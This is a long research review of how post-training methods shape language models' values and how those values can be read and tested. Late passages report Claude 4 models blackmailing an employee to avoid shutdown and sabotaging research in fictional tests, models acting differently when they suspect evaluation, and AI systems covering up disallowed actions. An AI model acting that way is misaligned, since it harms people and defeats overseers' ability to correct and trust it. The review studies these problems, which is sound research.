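The wide-gap experiment used labels that always favoured one side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how often the labels favoured each side. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They used SFT on different mixtures of those answers to produce eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that almost always sided with Democrats. Then they trained each version again.

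A second round of SFT erased the earlier leaning. A mixture somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic brought the model back to the middle, wherever it had started. DPO on a balanced mixture left each model close to where it had started, and a model with an extreme leaning became balanced only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side.

The formula for the best policy predicts this difference. A model that imitates an even mixture of two answers as well as it can will give each one half the time, whatever odds it started with. Under DPO, an even split in the comparisons gives the two answers equal scores, which leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the less likely answer would in theory have to win about 55% of comparisons to bring odds of 9 to 1 back to even, and about 61% if the odds started at 99 to 1. So a developer can collect balanced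 comparisons, train on them correctly and still end up with a model that favors one answer.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the others. With some starting models, no mixture restored balance. GRPO provides no training signal when every sampled answer is the same, so if a model never writes the Republican answer, GRPO can't reinforce it, even though it would earn a reward. PPO also trains only on responses the model writes, which may partly explain why it barely changed the models that had learned neutrality from WildChat.

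An earlier leaning can also persist after a model stops showing it. The researchers took models that sided with Democrats at the end of training and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. Among models trained in three stages, this flipped 83% of the Democratic answers if the model had originally leaned Republican, but 28% if it had leaned Democratic from the start. Among models trained in two stages, the difference was much smaller, 37% against 26%.

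These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters choosing numbered options, which is very different from giving someone advice in free text. But unlike the other studies, the experiment controls the starting point, the labels and the algorithm separately.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a comparison on much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own mixture of examples. They then compared these models with the finished products, which had also been through the later stages.

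The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on a programming task in which a script timed the model's solution. The researchers also ran automated checks on responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The two kinds of model scored very similarly throughout. To their surprise, the researchers concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. They warned against applying the result to other model families and noted that future versions of Gemini might differ.

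Caution about the result is justified because the experiment doesn't directly measure what preference comparisons do. Reinforcement learning at large companies also includes a good deal of other training, such as tasks with checkable answers. Readers who replied to Google DeepMind suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, or that the tests may miss what it changes. Another reader asked how much pretraining contributes compared with supervised fine-tuning, but the experiment can't answer that because every model in it had both.

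There is already a counterexample from another model family. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented model, through its training. Values related to safety became stronger during SFT but weaker during DPO, a shift few developers would want. The researchers could predict the changes during DPO fairly well from the preference dataset alone (a rank correlation of 0.74), so the comparisons probably caused them.

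### Word scores, stances and safety behaviour

Christian's team appears to credit pretraining, Bhatia's team SFT, and Google DeepMind the two together. But they measured different things and started at different points.

When a model names the greatest thing ever in one word, its answer depends on associations that training after pretraining rarely addresses, which helps explain why differences between Llama and Gemma remain in those answers. SFT examples often deal with immigration or abortion directly, even if only to decline to discuss them, and the smaller Llama and Qwen models shifted in the same direction on immigration when trained on the same examples. A leaning from pretraining can therefore persist in word scores even if SFT replaces the stances a model takes in conversation.

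Safety behaviour is a different case because developers target it at several stages of training. If SFT has already taught a model to refuse harmful requests, later training with the same aim has little left to change. The Gemini result may mean only that the stages trained for the same behaviour. A test in which reinforcement learning rewarded something that SFT had discouraged would better show which has the stronger effect.

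Most of these results fit the explanation that a stage of training changes a value to the extent that its data favours one side, and otherwise leaves in place what earlier stages taught. The two responses in an ordinary preference pair seldom take opposite sides on immigration, so ordinary pairs shift the model's stance less than pairs written to do so. If this is right, 100,000 comparisons about recipes, code and travel would barely affect how the model answers the daughter's question. Its balance between comfort and candour would stay roughly where SFT put it, or where pretraining did if the SFT examples never raised the issue.

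The explanation is incomplete. Training on UltraFeedback shifted stances on climate change even though its paired responses hardly differed in stance, and Liu and colleagues found that the same mixture of opinions had different effects under SFT and DPO. None of these studies takes all three measurements on the same model, which would be the obvious way to test the explanation.

### Comparisons inside the examples

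It is also hard to divide the credit between SFT and preference training because the two are not fully separate. Models now write many of the responses used for SFT, and those models have usually had preference training themselves.

In a follow-up study, Google DeepMind investigated three odd traits of Gemini: doubting that the year is 2026, using blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, varying only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but were largely absent with Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. The distress hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, and evidence suggests it comes partly from pretraining.

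About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's got rid of the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team doesn't know exactly why the trait survives in the remaining data.

Liu and colleagues found that opinions can spread in a similar way. They had models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer questions about common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, then trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but in every combination they tested, the smaller model's opinions shifted towards those of the model whose answers it was trained on.

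When SFT on WildChat makes a model neutral about immigration, the neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons. Some of what Bhatia's team attributes to SFT may therefore come from the choices of earlier annotators, which shaped the GPT-3.5 text that the new model learned to imitate. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much, because the company hasn't published those comparisons.

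## Can anyone read what a trained model has learned to value?

Even with full access to a trained model, it is hard to identify its values without studying how it was trained, for three reasons. Preference pairs don't record annotators' reasons, so a researcher has nothing to check an interpretation against. A reward model gives each response a score but no reasons for it. And DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model to examine.

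Only the annotators can supply the missing reasons. Tools that look inside a network can help explain the scores. The missing reward model is the easiest of the three problems to work around.

### A reward from two sets of probabilities

Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can compute DPO's implicit reward. They run a finished response through both models and add up how much more probable each token has become:

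$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Suppose the comforting answer to the daughter whose father has dementia has a total log probability of −160 under the reference policy and −140 under the trained one. With $\beta=0.1$, its implicit reward is 2. If the candid answer's log probability fell from −150 to −155, its implicit reward is −0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.5 means an annotator would pick the comforting answer 92% of the time.

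The sum also shows which words became more probable. Perhaps 12 of the comforting answer's 20 points come from its opening, "Ask him about her." Those words are kind, but they are also brief, practical and free of preaching, and training could have made them more probable for any of those reasons. So the calculation gives DPO the same kind of score that a reward model produces, and neither score shows the reasons behind it.

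The implicit reward also leaves out whatever the model favoured before preference training. If the reference policy already gives a certain short answer 90% of the time, that answer's implicit reward can't exceed 0.1 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.01, however strongly annotators prefer it. The calculation also requires the reference policy, so outsiders can't do it if the developer publishes only the finished model.

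In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of the feedback inside the policy itself. They fine-tuned small models with PPO or DPO and applied sparse autoencoders to the layers that changed most. They then trained a probe, a simple predictor, to tell from the resulting features whether a text was the kind that was rewarded. The probe's training examples were matched sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".

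In the film-review task, the reward for each word came from a published list of sentiment ratings, so the researchers could compare the probe's estimates with the true reward. No such list exists for moral choices. For HH-RLHF, they had a Llama model grade texts for toxicity, danger and bias, but those grades don't explain why Anthropic's workers chose as they did. A successful probe also shows only a correlation, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

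### A reward model with named parts

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a sum of parts that people can look up. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal numbers that a Llama 3 model produces halfway through the network at the ends of sentences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gave 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. They then discarded the upper half of the network and trained the rest on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the autoencoder fixed. The score is

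$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the response's last token and $w_i$ is the weight that training gave it.

To name the features, the researchers ran the finished model on a different preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what those passages had in common. For example, a feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" got a negative weight, and one labelled "ethical considerations" got a positive weight.

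Making the score readable didn't reduce accuracy, at least in the largest version. That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a Llama model of the same original size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered the benchmark score to 68.4. The versions built on a 3-billion-parameter model reached only 64.2.

### Is "ethical considerations" a value or a topic?

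The label sounds like a value, but of three passages behind it, one is a warning about privacy, never to ask for sensitive information by email. Another is an offer to discuss equality and respect instead, which steers the user away from something. The third is an invitation to "feel free to ask" further questions, which is how chatbots end all sorts of answers.

The feature's weight is slightly smaller than that of a feature for calculations and programming. The technical feature probably has its weight because responses that read like careful technical work tended to win, not because annotators considered arithmetic a moral value. The same explanation may hold for responses that read like a considerate assistant.

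A feature that is equally active in both responses cancels out of the comparison, so a positive weight reflects pairs in which one response had more of it. The weight is therefore evidence that annotators favoured the kind of language that activates the feature. To test whether the feature tracks a value, a researcher could compare two responses about a teenager's diary, one advising a parent to leave it alone and the other advising them to read it. If both activate the feature equally, it tracks the topic rather than a value. Another good test would be a response that respects the teenager's privacy without mentioning privacy.

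In a different test, the researchers took the feature that best separated chosen from rejected responses to safety prompts in one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in another benchmark. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly moved for everything else, including bad responses to the same prompts. So this feature, at least, isn't just a marker of dangerous subjects.

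This is causal evidence only about the last step, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features. Changing a feature's weight was therefore bound to change the score wherever that feature was active. The useful information is where the feature was active, but a feature that detected the wording of refusals could give much the same result as one that detected concern for safety.

### How much of the gain is style?

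Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used named features to study preference training. They froze two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and added a small trainable adapter at one layer. The adapter could only turn a sparse autoencoder's features up or down, so everything it learned was a change to those features. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

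A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern topics such as ethics, safety and honesty, while "style" features concern formatting, lists and punctuation. In the trained adapters, alignment features' share of active features fell by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one, while style features' share rose by 155% and 256%, respectively. One of the features the smaller model's adapter amplified most was for dashes.

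To see which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's control over each group and measured the training loss again. They also trained new adapters that couldn't change style features.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
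| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off the style features undid 58% of the smaller model's improvement and 21% of the larger one's. Switching off the alignment features undid 1% and 6%, respectively. Because the experiment intervened on the features directly, it shows that the adapters relied on style features to fit the preferences, which Ferrao's team call "style-hacking".

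The table also limits that conclusion. In the larger model, more than half of the improvement remained with both groups switched off, so much of what the adapter learned was neither style nor alignment as the researchers defined them. The new adapter reached 96% of the original improvement without any style features. The larger model therefore used style but could fit the same preferences almost as well with other features, though some of these may carry information about style under different names.

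The adapters are also poor stand-ins for a normally trained chatbot. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the larger model's win rate fell from 35% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero. The researchers suspect that, with no penalty for drifting, the adapter pushed style features to extremes and overwrote the content. A conventional SimPO run on the same model preserved its mathematical ability. The labels came from another reward model, so any preference for formatting may reflect that model rather than people.

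The TruthfulQA results are another reason not to read the "alignment" features as values. When these features were suppressed, their share of the active features fell by about half, yet both models scored slightly *higher* on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. TruthfulQA covers only a small part of honesty, but if the features had made the models truthful, suppressing them should have lowered their scores somewhat. The features may mostly mark text about honesty and safety.

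### Comparing scores with the human labels

A researcher can also compare a reward model's scores with properties of the text, without looking inside the network. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both models were trained on the same three datasets, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to label every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features a model might learn by accident.

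A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the other features held constant. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, while the points added for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These are correlations, and they depend on how GPT-4 labeled harmlessness. But the labels recorded whether each text was harmless, not whether it discussed harm, so the feature is closer to a value than a feature named on the basis of a few passages.

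The best-known result is that the trained model still gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". That figure covers the whole dataset, though the abstract could be read as meaning 26% of the pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human labels. In 18% of pairs the model disagreed with the human label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, and in 8% it disagreed only afterwards.

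That name seems too strong for an accuracy of 74%. Some of HH-RLHF's labels are careless or arbitrary, and a model that had learned the general pattern well should disagree with those. In the researchers' own analysis, GPT-4 rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. That two independently trained models disagree with the same labels suggests that the labels are wrong, though the models could also share a bias that the human labelers didn't have.

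To test for causes more directly, Revel's team had another language model rewrite the style of 1% of the pairs while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labels dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch from right to wrong on the pair rose by 12 or 13%. A more positive tone therefore seems to raise the reward slightly by itself, though a rewrite that changes tone usually changes other things too.

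### Showing people what the model inferred

None of these tools recovers the annotators' reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried to get those reasons by stating a preference model's guesses in plain language and letting people correct them.

The method starts from a collection of choices, such as everyday moral dilemmas. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each, and condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. It then judges which options rate higher on each dimension, and a regression uses these judgements to find the direction in a text embedding that corresponds to each dimension. A Bradley–Terry model of one person's choices can then use ten numbers with known meanings in place of the embedding's 4,096, which are hard to interpret.

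The researchers tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Each person made 20 choices. Some saw three of the model's inferences after every choice and could keep or remove them, and others could move each inference along a five-step scale. The table gives the change in accuracy on choices that the model hadn't seen.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
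| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adding corrections on a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

After the five pairs on which Ruth, Omar and Petra agreed, a system like this might list integrity, avoiding harm and good manners as values that each of them holds. Ruth could keep integrity and Petra could remove it, and their models would then differ despite their identical labels. The gain in accuracy from the corrections on moral dilemmas is evidence that such corrections contain information that the choices don't. They helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

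The gain doesn't prove that a named dimension caused any particular choice. People can only accept or reject the reasons on the list, and Wu's experiment showed how unreliable their own explanations can be. In the film study, keep-or-remove corrections didn't improve the predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. A description of someone's values can therefore feel right to them without being more accurate.

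The method fits a small model to each person's choices, so it doesn't show what a trained chatbot has learned to value either. The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses but didn't test them with people. Those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, and the examples the researchers give are mostly qualities such as conciseness, structure and clarity.

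### Who gets to look

Most of these tools need a reward model's weights or its training data. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick pointed out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that people inside and outside the companies scrutinised finished chatbots heavily, but developers had rarely released or rigorously evaluated the reward models behind them. Outsiders therefore could not examine the step at which developers turn people's judgements into a training target.

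Access to open models has improved greatly since then. The SARM paper compares its model with eight open reward models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on a public leaderboard. Outsiders can test such models in ways their developers never planned, as Christian's team did by scoring every token in the vocabulary. When developers also publish the preference pairs, anyone can audit them before training on them.

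The same comparison includes GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these are chat models acting as judges, not the reward models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to train their products. We can therefore learn little from their scores about what that training rewarded, and their inclusion doesn't show that closed companies have opened up.

Publishing reward models would also achieve less now than in 2023, because some developers no longer have a conventional reward model. For a model trained with DPO, the developer could usefully release the reference policy instead. Where a model grades responses against written rubrics, as in DeepSeek-V4, the developer could publish the rubrics.

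### Testing the behaviour instead

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it hard questions without examining its internals. This is worth doing, but the answers have the same weakness as Ruth, Omar and Petra's labels. Different values can produce the same answers unless the test's designer thought of a question where those values lead to different ones.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models, included readings of the model's internal activity. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, those readings linked an awareness of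 being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

What a model believes a test is for may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction.

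That finding comes from long practical tasks and may not carry over to requests for advice. If it does, it complicates tests of moral values, because a dilemma usually makes its purpose obvious. A model that treats the bereaved man's question as a test of honesty may answer differently from one that treats it as a test of compassion, even if both have learned the same values.

Watching ordinary use avoids some of this. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. But someone could read thousands of conversations about phones and rental deposits without learning what the model would tell a grieving mother.

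## Do the learned values hold in new situations, and does teaching reasons help?

A developer who can't read a model's values can still train it on one value and see how the others change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* does this with values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how its Claude models should behave and why. The researchers divided part of the constitution into 66 values, each with a one-line definition. They include giving honest feedback on creative work even when false praise is tempting, and answering without unrequested moralising.

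The researchers first used SFT to train four pretrained Olmo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 20,000 examples unrelated to the 66 values. They then took pairs of responses from six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and had another Qwen model judge which response in each pair better fitted a given value. They dropped 17 values that had too few clear pairs and built a set of 4,000 pairs for each of the other 49. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each set.

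The test had 11,188 scenarios that set two values against each other. In one, a gardener with a frost warning demands a yes or no on whether to prune the roses today, but an honest answer might have to admit uncertainty. The Qwen judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the value in question.

Let $a$ be a model's average score on value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its score afterwards. The generalization score is

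$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on not moralising, and 0.70 after training on honest feedback. It had 0.40 left to gain and gained 0.10, so $G$ is 0.25. If its score had fallen to 0.45 instead, it would have lost a quarter of its original 0.60, and $G$ would be −0.25.

Training on a value strengthened it but also changed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained value had an average score of 0.33, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. In the worst case, training on one value reduced the model's adherence to another by 79%.

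### Can a developer predict the side effects?

The researchers tested whether values that look similar before training also affect each other during training. They first measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the values' definitions. The rank correlation between these similarities and the generalization scores was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

They then compared the models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each value, they took the average activations for responses that supported the value and subtracted the average for responses that opposed it. The similarity between two values' results correlated at about 0.45 with the generalization scores. Any such measure could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact differently from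 how training on tact affects honesty.

So a developer can successfully train a model on pairs that fit a named value and still have little idea from the name what else will change. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, trained models to be warmer and found that they also made more errors and became more sycophantic.

The figure of 0.05 may understate how well definitions can predict the effects, because sentence embeddings tend to reflect a sentence's topic and can place opposites close together. For example, the list includes admitting uncertainty instead of stating unsupported claims as fact, and answering well-established questions without unnecessary hedging. Both concern hedging, but the first encourages it and the second discourages it. A careful human reader might have made better predictions from the same definitions. Still, the same kind of embedding predicted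 the effects much better from sample responses, which suggests that examples of behaviour contain information that the definitions leave out.

One possible cause of the side effects is that a single pair often fits several values. The researchers assigned each pair to only one value, but a response chosen for its honest feedback may also have been blunter. If this overlap were the main cause, activations computed from the training pairs should have predicted the side effects much better than activations from generic examples, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant. The side effects also appeared when the researchers used SFT on responses written specifically for one value.

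The pattern of side effects was very similar across models. After DPO, any two models' full sets of scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. Scores for the DPO and SFT versions of the same model correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, so here the training method and data mattered more than the network. But the same Qwen model labelled the pairs, wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, and any quirks in how it interprets values would make the models look more alike.

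The researchers also tested whether trained values hold under pressure. They trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated one of those values into its conversations, as if the model had written it. A user then asked to hear more. Models whose six values had similar activations were more likely to return to them (a correlation of 0.43), while similarity among the definitions had no significant effect. A model can therefore fail to stick to a set of values even when their descriptions suggest a coherent character.

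### New wording and new subjects

Early results, from 2024, were mixed on whether the score that training produces carries over to unfamiliar text. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) proves that under certain conditions a model trained with DPO will probably judge new prompts correctly. For example, a model that has learned to say yes to cautious statements and no to reckless ones should correctly judge a new statement about safe investments. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with separate reward models trained on the same data. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at most.

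Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A separate reward model condenses the whole response into one internal representation and scores that. Raising the score of one response therefore also raises the scores of others with similar representations, even if they use different words. DPO's implicit reward instead adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "Absolutely" and can lower the reward for responses that begin with it, even though both words express agreement.

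To show this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four handwritten replies of each type. Both learned to rank those replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the replies, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also note that proofs like Im and Li's cover new prompts only when the possible responses are the same as in training.

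Eight replies are an extreme case. The researchers also trained six small models on UltraFeedback, which gave less dramatic results.

| Test responses | Accuracy of separate reward model | Accuracy of implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did worse on new wording but better on new subjects, and the researchers leave explaining the second result to future work. When they trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of model did little better than guessing on chat and code.

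A separate reward model also did better than a DPO model on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Language models wrote four answers to each question, each in a different style, and then a request to suit each style. For example, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model picked the right answer in 63% of pairs and the DPO model in 55%. Both were built on Llama 3.1.

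These experiments don't test moral judgement. They matter most to anyone who uses a DPO model's implicit reward to find out what the model values, because rewording an answer could change its score without changing its advice. They are weaker evidence of what the model will do, since it writes answers in its own words and doesn't have to rank paraphrases.

### Stating the values outright

A developer can write values down instead of leaving training to infer them from choices. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. SFT then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement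 learning proceeds as in RLHF. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

The second stage still produces preference pairs. The judge reads the principle, but the reward model gets only the prompt, the two responses and the judge's choice. If the principle is honesty and the honest response is also the kinder one, as in the first five pairs that Ruth, Omar and Petra labelled, the reward model has no information about which quality decided the choice. The written principle still helps the developer, because anyone can read it, object to it, and have the judge relabel the data under a different one.

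Written principles leave room for judgement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this alignment discretion in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* and distinguish three cases. If every principle favours the same response, the principles settle the choice. If principles favour different responses, the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. If no principle favours either response, the annotator can choose freely.

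In the daughter's question, honesty and kindness conflict. When the judge is a language model, its own training determines which principle takes priority, and readers can't learn the ranking from the published principles.

Buyl and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants principles to constrain annotators more can change the principles or the response pairs so that the principles less often conflict or favour neither response. But removing pairs in which principles conflict also removes evidence about which principle should win when, for example, honesty and kindness conflict. Pairs on which all the principles agree can't provide that evidence because they don't require annotators to choose between principles.

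### Training on good reasons

A developer can also include the reasons in the text that the model learns to write. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude reads a company's email and learns that an employee about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the employee. Other dilemmas tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

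Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem to the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless, which was mostly ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one unfamiliar dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI's name wasn't Claude.

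The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across three such dilemmas.

| Added training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, with responses that discuss the ethics of the choice | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
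| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The first kind of training used about 10,000 examples of good behaviour that closely resembled the test, yet it helped only a little. Selecting examples by their score from the preference model used in Claude's RLHF worked even worse. The researchers believe this score was a poor measure of good behaviour in this setting. If so, a score that developers rely on to train a chatbot did not work well in a new kind of situation.

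In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma, as the daughter does, and the model only gives advice. Training on this data matched the result of the largest set of test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved more often than some later models.

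Kutasov's team concludes that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone. The results support this but don't fully separate the effect of teaching reasons from that of other improvements. The researchers gave the model extra instructions to get responses that discussed ethics, then removed the instructions before training. The most successful version of these instructions told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the responses contained more reasoning but probably also more caution and deference. The final rewrite of the advice may also have improved its conclusions as well as its explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep the model's actions the same and change only the reasons given for them.

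The team used these examples for SFT, which Bhatia and colleagues found to set most of a model's stances, so the experiment doesn't directly compare reasons with preference pairs. The team reports similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Documents and stories about the model

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning to train models on text about Claude. A language model wrote documents discussing the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The researchers trained a pretrained model on these in the same way as on ordinary text, then gave it generic chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table because the models started from an earlier stage.

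Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers think stories help because a narrator can explain why a character makes a decision, but they don't know whether any story about a kind AI would work as well.

The researchers worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The text may have partly taught them facts about a character called Claude without making them fully adopt Claude's values.

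Other groups are trying similar methods. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Cho and colleagues train models on documents describing desired principles before the main alignment training, to help the alignment training generalise better. Another group trains on documents about a model following its specification, so that training on one part of the specification carries over to the rest.

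Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is more cautious. It reports that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in "notable instances of unwanted behavior", including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. One reason it gives for studying models' internals is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The incidents suggest that the better methods haven't solved the problem, though they don't show which kind of training failed. Kutasov's team tested mainly mid-sized and small models on a limited set of situations, and said that the techniques might work less well as models become more capable.

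### Do reasons remove the guesswork?

Reasons reduce the guesswork about motives. If an example response says that the grieving mother should hear the truth because deceiving her would wrong her, that reason rules out Petra's concern with politeness as the motive and makes Omar's concern with harm unlikely. The advice experiment suggests that including reasons can help a model behave well in situations its training didn't cover.

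The model still has to interpret the reason, including whether saying "nobody knows" or staying silent counts as deception. Its interpretation will depend mostly on how people use words like "deception" in its pretraining data. The study of 66 values gives some reason to doubt that a developer can predict the result from the text. Even with SFT on responses written to express a stated value, the wording of the definitions was a poor guide to the side effects. However, this isn't a direct test of training on reasons, because those models were trained on responses that followed the definitions, not on documents explaining them.

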